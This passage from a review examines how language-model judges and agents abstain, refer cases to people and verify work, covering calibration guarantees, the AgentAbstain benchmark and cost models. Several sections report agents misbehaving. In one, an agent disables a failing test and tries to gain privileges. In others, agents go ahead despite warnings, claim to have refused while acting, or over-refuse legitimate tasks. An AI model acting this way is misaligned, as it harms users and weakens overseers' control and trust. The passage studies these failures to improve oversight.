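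An appendix to the paper reports that, at the 20% limit, this correction cuts coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but reduces it little on TriviaQA and PopQA. The researchers consider the correction far too strict, because neighbouring pairs release almost the same verdicts, and they expect the coverage that could be properly guaranteed to be much closer to 82%. That is plausible, and the average error on new questions was below the limit. But the guarantee requires at least 95% of calibrations to keep to the limit, and an average doesn't show how many did, so the measured 82% doesn't have the full guarantee.

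Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate across all released verdicts. Suppose a judge releases 900 verdicts on whether briefings cite their sources, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 on whether briefings are fair, of which 30% are wrong. Its 48 errors in 1,000 verdicts are within a 5% limit, despite the high error rate on fairness. A council that cares about fairness would need to calibrate on fairness cases alone. The average also combines false acceptances with false rejections, so it can't provide the separate probabilities that Chow's rule needs when one kind of error is worse than the other.

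The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the main results, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the limit applies to disagreement with Qwen2.5-7B. If that model mislabelled 3% of the released cases, a measured error rate of 5% could mean a true rate from 2% to 8%. Coverage also depended heavily on the choice of grader. When Qwen3-14B judged the NQ-Open answers with a 15% limit, coverage was 56% with Qwen2.5-7B's labels and zero when an answer had to match the reference word for word. Word-for-word matching is clearly too strict here, but for an open-ended constraint it may be much harder to tell which grader is right.

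The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The researchers say that a new task, judge or answering model requires a new calibration. With the same judge, questions and 20% error limit, coverage on NQ-Open was 82% for answers by Qwen3-8B and 47% for answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Thresholds set on traffic briefings would carry no guarantee for planning applications, and a council that switched to a new agent would have to label cases again. Calibrating on 200 labelled cases instead of 1,000 still kept errors within the limit, but it cut coverage on HotpotQA from 74% to 55%.

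### Errors made with full confidence

Entropy measures how much a model's possible answers vary, not how likely the model is to be wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested entropy as a trigger for abstention on four small models that answered trivia and medical questions. To calculate one version, semantic entropy, researchers ask a model the same question several times, group the replies by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero, whether that answer is right or wrong.

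On trivia, a large share of Qwen3 4B's answers, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy close to zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 300 answers share the lowest score and 24 of them are wrong, releasing all 300 gives an 8% error rate, so the system can meet a 5% limit only by releasing nothing.

Phillips and colleagues found such a floor when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. Using entropy measures, they could not get the error rate below 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question. When they set thresholds for stricter targets, with no safety margin for chance, the actual error rate stayed well above the targets. With a Clopper-Pearson bound, the system would probably have withheld most of the answers, much as the judges did at the 5% limit. The bound can keep an overconfident judge from being used, but it can't identify which of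 the judge's confident verdicts are wrong.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using answers already marked right or wrong, and combined its output with entropy. This improved most results, but on the hardest medical questions, adding the classifier to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports a comparable experiment with a more complex trained score. At the 5% limit, coverage rose from zero to 71% on PopQA but fell from 12% to zero on TriviaQA. Both approaches need labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

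The models that Phillips and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters and were producing answers rather than judging them. Larger models may make fewer confident errors, but they still make some. In the study by Zhang, Huang and Qiu, the two OpenAI models that accepted altered network records gave the same wrong verdicts all three times. A rule that abstains when repeated verdicts differ would have released all of those wrong verdicts.

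### Agreement with people instead of correct answers

Many open-ended constraints have no correct answer, so a guarantee can only cover how often a judge agrees with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers such a guarantee for judges that choose the better of two texts. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and the method is meant to reach it in at least 90% of calibrations.

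The method measures a judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with a few examples of how a person chose between other texts. Where possible, each prompt uses a different person's choices. Each prompt simulates an annotator, and the judge's confidence is low when the five answers disagree. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. The system abstains if the strongest judge isn't confident enough.

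The method also avoids much of the problem of searching through many thresholds. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step until the upper bound on disagreement exceeds the limit. Because the order is fixed, the method can end on a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold passes its own test. This happens at most 10% of the time, so a single judge needs no further correction.

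The table compares the method with simpler rules over 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement on summaries and 85% on chatbot replies.

| Rule | Coverage, summaries | Runs that met the target, summaries | Coverage, chatbot replies | Runs that met the target, chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, never abstains | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, abstains when confidence is below the target | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
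| GPT-4, threshold tuned on labelled cases, no safety margin | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Three judges, threshold with safety margin | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

Taking the confidence score at face value missed the target error rate in most runs on summaries and nearly all runs on chatbot replies. Tuning the threshold without a margin met the target about half the time, as expected from a rule that aims exactly at it. With the margin, the system met the target about as often as promised and released a similar number of verdicts. It also relied less on GPT-4, the most expensive model, which decided only 17.5% of the chatbot cases released. The result held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from some chatbots and tested on replies from others, although the task was the same.

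*SCOPE* confirmed that untuned thresholds don't keep errors within a set limit. With the limit at 10%, its four judges were wrong on 18% to 25% of the verdicts they released on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Badshah and colleagues then asked each judge twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and averaged the two probabilities. A judge that favours whichever reply comes first ends up near 50–50 and abstains. With calibrated thresholds, the average error rate was just under 10%, and the share of comparisons judged ranged from 25% for the smallest judge to 54% for the largest.

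The paper reports that Trust or Escalate covered only 17% to 23% of the same cases. The comparison is uneven because Badshah and colleagues reduced Trust or Escalate's confidence score to a count of five votes, which can take only three values, and did not pass cases between judges. The two methods also have different guarantees. *SCOPE* keeps the error rate within the limit on average over many possible calibrations. Its average error rate was so close to the 10% limit that a user who calibrates once could easily exceed it.

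Trust or Escalate has performed less well on other data. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran it with newer judges on four sets of human preferences, with a target of 85% agreement. On HH-RLHF, a set about helpful and harmless replies, it met the target in only 47% of runs with one chain of three judges and 37% with another. They trained a small network to rank the verdicts people would agree with above the others, using about 3,000 extra examples for each set. With this network, the share of runs that met the target rose in all eight combinations of data and judges, but it reached 90% in only two. On HH-RLHF, it rose to 52% and 43%.

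Jin, Tao and colleagues attribute the problem to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. That may explain part of it, but can't easily explain all of it. With a single judge and a fixed order of thresholds, a poor score should make the procedure stop early and abstain more, but its error-rate guarantee should still hold. The way the three judges' thresholds work together may also have contributed.

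Choosing among more than two texts appears to be harder still. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges picked the best of ten candidates, with a target of 81% agreement. Calibrating a single threshold met the target in 48% to 79% of runs. Making a shortlist first, then choosing from it or abstaining, met it in 90% to 97%.

The shortlist is sensible because a judge's probability spreads thinly over ten candidates. But the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When the largest judge chose among summaries using one of the single-threshold versions, agreement averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most about one run in six could then fall below 81%, but the paper reports that nearly one in four did.

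Human disagreement also affects what happens after a judge abstains. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions per case for a sample of chatbot cases. People disagreed more about the cases on which the judge abstained, with an average of 82% siding with the majority, compared with 90% when the judge gave a verdict. This raises the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, because a single reviewer of those cases is more likely to give an answer that most other people would reject. The council might need several readers for them, or a report of how the readers split.

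## Agents that should stop: 263 pairs of tasks

When a judge abstains from a verdict, somebody can still decide the case later. An agent may have to abstain from an irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion, and it may find the reason to stop only after it has started the task. *AgentAbstain* tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask the user about it.

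### One change per pair

Both tasks in a pair run in the same kind of simulated environment, such as a mailbox or a booking system. They differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. For example, a request to send a patient's record might include the patient's name in one task but not in the other.

Each pair contains one task the agent should do and one it should refuse, and the agent passes only by getting both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, because it gets one task in every pair wrong. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability *p* would pass *p* × (1 − *p*) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

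The pairs cover eight reasons to stop. The last column gives the average share of pairs that 17 models passed, calculated from their published scores.

| Reason to stop | Example | When the agent can tell | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | During the work | 28% |
| Conflicting instructions | Book the same cabin class and also a different one | Before starting | 33% |
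| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company's Slack channel | Before starting | 36% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | Before starting | 39% |
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | Before starting | 51% |
| Newly discovered risk | Files in a folder the user wants emptied carry the label "do not delete" | During the work | 55% |
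| Failed tool | The only tool for a necessary step keeps returning errors | During the work | 56% |
| Missing tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | Before starting | 67% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, and worst when they had to notice that two statements contradicted each other. The researchers conclude that the kind of problem matters more than when it becomes visible. The best and worst results fit that conclusion, but the researchers group the reasons for stopping loosely. They put "high stakes" and "newly discovered risk" together, although the scores differ by 19 points.

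To score the agent, a program searches the log for actions that change the environment, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message refuses or asks a question. Both checks must give the right result on the 131 pairs where the agent is asked to make a change. In the other 132 pairs, the agent is asked only for a report, so the score depends only on GPT-5.4's judgement.

### Better at acting than at stopping

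Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. GPT-4o passed the fewest, 33.0%. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have refused.

If success on one task in a pair were independent of success on the other, the models would have passed both tasks in about 48% of the pairs (0.806 × 0.591). They passed both in 45.7%. An agent that can do a task is therefore no more likely than another to recognize when it should leave the task alone.

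Gemini and Opus tied for the top score. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and refused 65.4% of those it should have refused. Opus completed 76.5% and refused 79.0%, and was the only model whose refusal rate was higher than its completion rate.

The models were about equally careful whether or not a task would have changed the environment. Among the tasks they should have refused, they refused or raised a question on 63% of those that would have changed it and 62% of those that asked only for a report.

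In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send it and failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. A test that checked only whether money had moved would have counted all three as safe.

### The flight cancelled too early

*AgentAbstain* opens with a user asking an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then looks for a seat and finds none. It tells the user that the rebooking failed, and the user is left without a flight.

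The agent's final message is honest, and each step is part of what the user asked for, but the agent took the steps in the wrong order. Searching for seats changes nothing, so the agent could have done that first and cancelled only after finding one. A judge that reads the final message reads it too late to prevent the cancellation. A mechanical check could help by blocking the cancellation until a search has returned an available seat.

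In the benchmark's flight task, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the reservation before pointing this out. The contradiction was in the request, so they could have noticed it before using any tool.

Even an explicit condition did not always stop the agents. In another task, agents were told to cancel a trip only if verification of the traveller succeeded, but the researchers had broken the verification tool. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 confirmed the traveller's identity with a different tool and then cancelled. The researchers count Opus's cancellation as a failure, although it arguably met the condition.

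In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only during the work. The researchers looked for this warning in each of 1,637 runs of these tasks. Agents failed 37% of these runs. In 74% of the failures, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the warning. In 23%, the warning never appeared, and in the remaining 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the warning.

The 74% doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the agents mostly recognized the warnings but didn't comply. A model can receive a warning without recognizing it, especially if it has to compare two records to see the conflict. Some agents clearly did recognize the warning, such as GPT-5.4, which remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it for the user anyway.

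Wang and colleagues studied only failed team runs, but *AgentAbstain* also includes successes, so it can show how often agents go ahead despite a visible warning. After the warning appeared, Opus 4.7 went ahead 29% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 62% of the time.

### Stopping silently, and claiming to have stopped

Suppose an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. The file's metadata gives 2024, but the official register gives 2025. The agent should point out the conflict and not write the briefing. The table shows how often runs ended in each of four ways on all the tasks that agents should have refused.

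| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was refusing, or that it had a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Nothing about a reason to stop | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | That the work was done | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | That it had refused or held back | 2.6% |

The rarest outcome, which occurred in 115 runs, is also the most dangerous, because a user who believes the agent refused has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had this outcome in about one in ten of the runs where the task would have changed the environment.

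The benchmark counts a silent halt as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. If silent halts counted as correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass about 75% of the pairs instead of 59%, and Kimi K2.5 would pass 58% instead of 34%. Software around the agent could also catch many of these halts by comparing the requested action with the log and reporting that the action never happened.

### Telling agents to be careful

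The researchers also tried adding a strict instruction to the prompt. It told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask a question if it was not.

| Model | Strict instruction | Did what it should | Refused what it should | Pairs passed | Refused good tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
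| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The instruction raised the share of pairs passed by over 20 points for the two models that had been too eager to act. It lowered the share by eight points for Opus, which was already cautious and began to refuse two in five of the tasks it should have done. Opus stopped more often but did not get noticeably better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

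With the instruction, Gemini and DeepSeek got better at telling the paired tasks apart, but the researchers had written it with all eight reasons in mind, so it worked partly as a list of hints. A single milder sentence, of the sort any careful firm might write, raised Gemini's score to 55.6% and DeepSeek's to 47.8%.

Gemini 3 Flash passed at least 60% of the pairs with the strict instruction, and Opus 4.7 passed 64.1% when the researchers ran it in different agent software. These results also undercut the claim that no model can pass 60%.

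### Disputable labels and newer models

Language models generated all the tasks and environments. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed, but at least one of the published cases is open to dispute. In that case, a location log puts a user at two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. The researchers call this implausible for a pedestrian and fault models that described the user as "likely in transit". But about 42 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car, so the models' explanation is reasonable unless the task made clear that the user was on foot. The case is in the conflicting-evidence category, and labels like this may be part of the reason agents scored worst there. Testing people on the same pairs would help to settle this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

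Each model attempted each task once. When the researchers ran two models three times, GPT-5.5's result changed on 20% of the pairs and Kimi K2.5's on 33%, but their total scores moved by only about three points. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The newest models in *AgentAbstain*'s test, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of late 2026. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 60 different pairs. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.0% and Claude Opus 5 passed 38.3%, which suggests that a recent model can still be poor at stopping. These scores aren't comparable with *AgentAbstain*'s, because both tasks in a *HERA* pair have the same request, and a change to the environment makes one of them impossible. With only 60 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but the gap between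 the two models is too large to be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the software that controls the model's instructions, tools and stopping rules. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on training tasks, had a model diagnose Luna's failures, revised the software, generated harder tasks and repeated the process six times. Luna's score on the 60 pairs rose from 48.3% to 70.0%. The same software raised Astra's score from 70.0% to 80.0% without further tuning. Adding only an instruction to abstain made Luna refuse more impossible tasks but complete fewer possible ones, and its score fell from 48.3% to 46.7%.

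Repeatedly generating harder tasks may not have been necessary. A simpler version, which created new tasks only from Luna's original failures, passed 73.3% of the pairs, two pairs more than the full method. That difference is too small to show which is better.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests give a model no reason to stop. If a test counts only correct answers, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 100 questions but would guess ten of them correctly. It gains ten points by guessing and loses none for the 90 wrong answers. Tests that count only completed tasks give agents the same incentive.

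A penalty changes this. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and a refusal scores zero, guessing pays only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80%. This is Chow's rule applied to points instead of money.

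Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones, so a wrong answer in effect loses as much as a correct one gains. The test therefore rewards a guess that is 60% likely to be right, which would be too lenient for medical advice.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis results page is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. When they didn't have the right answer, both models nearly always declined to answer.

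This rate doesn't show how often a user will get a wrong answer, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Since the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate must have been around 57%, far above the 4% of the two Gemini models. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. The rate also doesn't separate guesses from sincere mistakes, where a model is wrong about something it seemed to know.

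Access to a search tool can also make a model less likely to refuse. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

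Most of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose share of correct refusals fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points. Search therefore did little harm to most of these models, but it didn't help them recognize that a question had no answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

### What reaches a person

An agent that stops properly often passes the case to somebody else. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents do this when something outside their control blocks the work. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files it had no permission to change. Within five steps it had enough evidence that only a person with higher privileges could help. Instead of stopping, it tried to gain those privileges itself, disabled the failing test and continued until it ran out of steps.

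Across eight models, in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show that it needed help, but a third of these runs still used all 80 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finished work. This explanation is plausible, but their remedies don't test it because they leave the training unchanged.

The simplest remedy was a tool for passing the task to a person. It cut the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which an agent tried something unsafe after it had enough evidence, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The instructions that came with the tool made clear that an unfinished task was acceptable, which may explain some of the improvement. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and hardly benefited.

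The person then receives a ticket from the agent. According to a model that judged these tickets, they almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and tested. Whoever takes over such a case must reconstruct the rest from the log or risk mistaking an untested repair for a tested one.

Even with a complete ticket, a single reviewer may decide wrongly, since people overlook things and, as Jung and colleagues found, disagree more about the cases that a judge declines. The number of cases also matters. Half the tasks in *AgentAbstain* contain a reason to stop, but the share is probably much smaller in ordinary work. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, 50 of which it should refuse, and behaves as Opus 4.7 did in the test. Without the strict instruction, it refers about 40 of the 50 bad tasks to a person, along with 179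 good ones. With the instruction, it refers about 46 bad tasks and 387 good ones. Catching about seven more bad tasks therefore takes about 215 extra reviews, or roughly 30 for each. That could be worthwhile to prevent a mistaken bank transfer, but hardly to improve a draft that councillors will read anyway.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad task, but nearly nine in ten referrals under the strict instruction are unnecessary. If the extra referrals made the reviewer less attentive, the benefit could disappear. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of the bad tasks referred without the instruction, stopping about 36, but only 75% of those referred with it, stopping about 35.

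## In what order to use the three bases

The order of the checks affects how many cases reach a reviewer. Most published designs follow one of two orders. Some start with the most authoritative evidence and don't let weaker evidence overturn it. Others start with the check that requires the fewest resources, and fetch evidence or ask a person only if the result is uncertain.

### Best evidence first

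In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues instruct coding agents to write checking programs that first examine the state of the environment, such as a database before and after the task. If the final state is wrong, the work fails, whatever the agent being checked said. The program examines the conversation only for requirements that the state doesn't record, and it skips any requirement that the available evidence can't show.

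*VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks agents operating a computer, applies a similar rule to the agent's own claims. A saved file or a database query can show that the agent met a requirement, but the agent's message that it has finished can only suggest where to look. If the evidence doesn't show whether the requirement was met, it stays "unknown". *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instead gives no credit and records what was missing or what was wrong with the criterion. Either result is a reason to hold back a payment. But when agents are being compared, giving no credit lowers an agent's score for a fault in the criterion.

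Several papers rank kinds of evidence. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) ranks running code highest, then academic papers, official documents and books, web pages, and the model's memory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, places expert judgement, weak signals and the model's own opinion in its three lowest tiers. These rankings are a rough guide, because even a high-ranking source can fail to settle the question, as the passages from solar-cell papers did.

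*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks by where their standard of correctness comes from. It places a second model's answer on the lowest level, with the agent's own word, because the two models' errors are related. That seems too strict. Related errors make a second judge less useful, but not useless, as the calculation below shows.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checkers with human graders on 120 completed computer tasks. Programs that inspected the state of the software agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a model that read the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. This supports checking the state first when a program can read it, but a program can't determine whether a briefing is fair by inspecting the software's state.

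*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also supports relying on evidence over impressions. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, a system that attached evidence to each verdict matched the official results more often than the best score-only judge tested. In one case, the official check had rewarded a program that broke the task's printed acceptance condition, and the system showed this with a runnable counterexample. The system may therefore have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the official results.

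### Cheapest check first

You et al. distinguish judges by how they decide to use a tool. Some follow a fixed rule based on the type of case, sending code to an interpreter and factual claims to a search engine. Others rely on what they already have and search only if the support seems weak. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* takes this second approach, as does *TRACE* (2026), which fills in missing product details for online shops. Its judge searches the web only when it considers the supplied evidence insufficient.

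The survey recommends starting with a light check and passing weak cases to tools, other agents or people, but its comparison doesn't test that order. The comparison covers five judges that carry out extra checks and three models that only reason. On one set of paired replies, the best checking judge scored 83.7% and the reasoning models scored 70.4% to 73.9%. The other four checking judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On another set, the best reasoning model led by a point. The systems use different underlying models, and choosing between two fixed replies rarely requires fetching evidence.

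Afoud and Wu build the cheapest-first order into the agent's software:

1. Programs called gates check each plan, step and answer for simple faults, such as an empty result or an answer of the wrong type.
2. A model judges only what the gates have passed, and only on questions that no program can answer, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
3. A rejection sends the work back to the stage where the fault arose. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent abstains and names the stage that failed.

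Part of this design was tested in 47 runs on five questions that each required linking four facts. Llama 3.1 8B served as both agent and judge. Ordinary agents never produced an answer. Agents with gates, but no planning step or judge, went through the five questions twice, giving eight answers and two abstentions. The second pass repeated the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions answered out of five.

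Gates led to eight of the nine corrections in the pilot and the judge to one. The judge took part in only seven runs and saw only what the gates had let through, so these counts don't show that gates are better at finding errors. About a third of rejections led to a correction for both gates (8 of 24) and the judge (1 of 3). The agents with gates also had software that stopped them from repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain why those agents finished. No agent gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't show whether the judge would have caught one. Nobody tried the checks in a different order.

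The judge successfully caught only one bad answer, which consisted of a placeholder. Afoud and Wu then wrote three lines of code that would catch it without a judge. They suggest using a judge during development, writing a gate for each kind of error it repeatedly catches, and keeping the judge for errors of meaning. A few informal runs with larger models support this division, because the judge rejected fluent answers that had passed every gate but weren't supported by the evidence.

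### What a cheap first check can miss

Pitis and colleagues ran the best test of using a small verifier as a first check. They used 543 conversations, each with about 14 rules, and asked whether the agent had broken any of them. They scored each checker by F1, which combines the share of violations it finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. The small verifier alone scored 0.885, and a larger judge alone scored 0.922. When the verifier picked the three rules most likely to be broken and the larger judge decided whether they had been, the score rose to 0.946.

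The larger judge still read every conversation, so the improvement came from giving it a shorter list of rules. With ten or fewer questions to check, the pair did slightly worse than the larger judge alone (0.930 against 0.944). In another version, the verifier decided most conversations itself and sent the larger judge only the quarter it was least sure about. This scored 0.928, about the same as the larger judge reading everything, although Pitis and colleagues had tuned the verifier's threshold on the test conversations.

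The same approach did much worse on 50 real calls about insurance benefits. The verifier passed about 19% of the violations, usually with at least 90% confidence. It flagged at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained any. Having a person review the 30% of calls with the most uncertain verdicts would raise that only to 87.4%. To find the rest, a person would have to review every call in which the verifier found no violations, which was 34% of all calls. A first check therefore saves work safely only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

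### The cost of 1,000 verdicts

A calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. Passing a faulty output costs 20 and rejecting a good one costs 1, so

loss = 20 × faulty outputs passed + good outputs rejected

The error rates come from Han and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 5.5 on solar-cell answers. Without a key, the false acceptance rate was 11.1% and the false rejection rate was 30.7%. With a key, they were 0.1% and 2.3%. When two judges work together, an output passes only if both accept it. The correlation between their errors is 0.391, the average that Kohli found among nine models. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from different tasks and judges, and nobody has measured them on briefings.

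| Arrangement | Faulty outputs passed | Good outputs rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| One judge, no key | 22.2 | 245.6 | 690 |
| Two judges, independent errors | 2.5 | 415.8 | 465 |
| Two judges, correlated errors | 10.2 | 349.3 | 553 |
| Two correlated judges, a person decides splits | 10.2 | 141.9 | 346 + 231 × cost of a review |
| One judge with a key | 0.2 | 18.4 | 22 + 1,000 × price of a reference |

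If the judges' errors were independent, both would pass a faulty output 1.2% of the time (0.111²). The correlation between their errors adds 0.391 × 0.111 × 0.889, raising the rate to 5.1%. The second judge still lowers the loss by 137. It needs to read only the 577 outputs that the first judge accepted, so it is worth using if each verdict costs less than about 0.24.

The judges disagree on 231 outputs, of which 207 are good. Without a reviewer, the rule rejects all 231. A reviewer who is always right would accept the 207 good ones, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than 207 / 231, or about 0.90, per case. This reasoning is Chow's rule applied to groups of cases. It also makes review worthwhile below about 0.46 per case for outputs that both judges rejected, and below about 0.44 for those that both accepted. If review costs less than about 0.44 per case, a person should therefore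 check all 1,000 outputs.

The calculation can also compare the two published orders. If a reference costs *r*, the best-evidence-first order, which gets one for every output, gives a loss of 22 + 1,000*r*. The cheapest-first order uses two judges and gets a reference only when they disagree. Its loss is about 351 + 231*r*, assuming the judge with a key is as accurate on those cases as on the rest. Best-evidence-first therefore has the lower loss when *r* is below about 0.43, and cheapest-first is better between 0.43 and 0.87. Above 0.87, it is better to reject the outputs on which the judges disagree without getting a reference.

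Nearly all of the 351 comes from outputs that the two judges agreed on and got wrong. Fetching evidence only after a disagreement can't correct those errors, for the same reason that reviewing uncertain insurance calls found so few of the missed violations.

### What reverses the order

The case for starting with judges is stronger when references are expensive or outdated. Suppose, as a worst case, that every outdated reference reverses the verdict based on it. If 11% of references are outdated, the judge with a key does no better than two correlated judges without one, even if the references are free. Judges may not notice a faulty reference, as Shah and colleagues found with an incomplete index, so somebody should check a reference's date and completeness before relying on it to decide the verdict.

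Abstention can come first when an action is irreversible. At a cost of 20 for each faulty output passed, relying on one judge is only slightly better than rejecting everything. Above about 25, rejecting everything is better than relying on that judge, and above about 44 it is better than relying on the two correlated judges. The judge with a key remains worthwhile until the cost reaches about 3,900. An agent about to make a large bank transfer should therefore prepare the payment and stop. The payment should go out only on the basis of a decisive record, such as the customer's signed instruction, or with approval from a person with authority. For a draft that is easy to correct, holding everything back would usually do more harm than the errors it prevents.

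A reviewer's value depends on what they know. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If they get one in ten split cases wrong, review is worth only about 0.60 per case. If they get more than 30% wrong, rejecting every split case gives a lower loss, even if the reviews are free. With a reviewer who tosses a coin, the loss returns to 690, the same as with one judge. Passing a case to someone who reads the same material with no more expertise may therefore achieve very little.

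### The council's briefing

The four constraints on the council's briefing require using the three bases in different orders. The council can sort the constraints by hand instead of relying on a model's view of what code can check. Rhodes found that view unreliable for real regulation.

A program should check the word limit, where a model's opinion would add nothing.

The figures should be checked first against the trial report, which is the best evidence, is already in the folder and takes little effort to consult. A program can search the report for each number. A judge with the report open should then read the sentence around every figure, including those that matched, because the misleading claim about a 25% fall contains a correct number. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, all three judges in one comparison did better when they could see the source, but the best F1 was still only 0.476.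 A person should therefore check the few figures on which the decision depends. If the report doesn't cover a point, the agent should remove the claim or say that the evidence is missing, because a second judge can't supply it.

No single reference can establish whether the briefing is fair, but parts of its fairness can be checked against one. The drivers' group and the road-safety charity each know their own main argument, so the council can ask each whether the briefing states it correctly. Neither is a neutral judge of the overall balance. In Yin's terms, comparing the briefing with the letters can confirm correctness, that it reports their arguments accurately, but not completeness, because the letters may not contain every argument that matters.

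The overall balance needs a second judgement, preferably from a different model, and then a person's if the two disagree. That person will usually have the same folder as the models, so the calculation is wrong to assume that the reviewer is always right. Several readers would be better than one, and if they disagree, the councillors should see how they split. Somebody should also read a sample of the briefings that both models passed.

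The agent should first abstain from making the recommendation. It can set out what the trial supports and what remains uncertain, and a judge can check those statements against the report. The councillors should decide how much longer journeys may become in exchange for fewer injuries. If they still want a draft recommendation, the agent can make it conditional, for example by proposing a second trial if they think one town's results are too little evidence for a permanent change.
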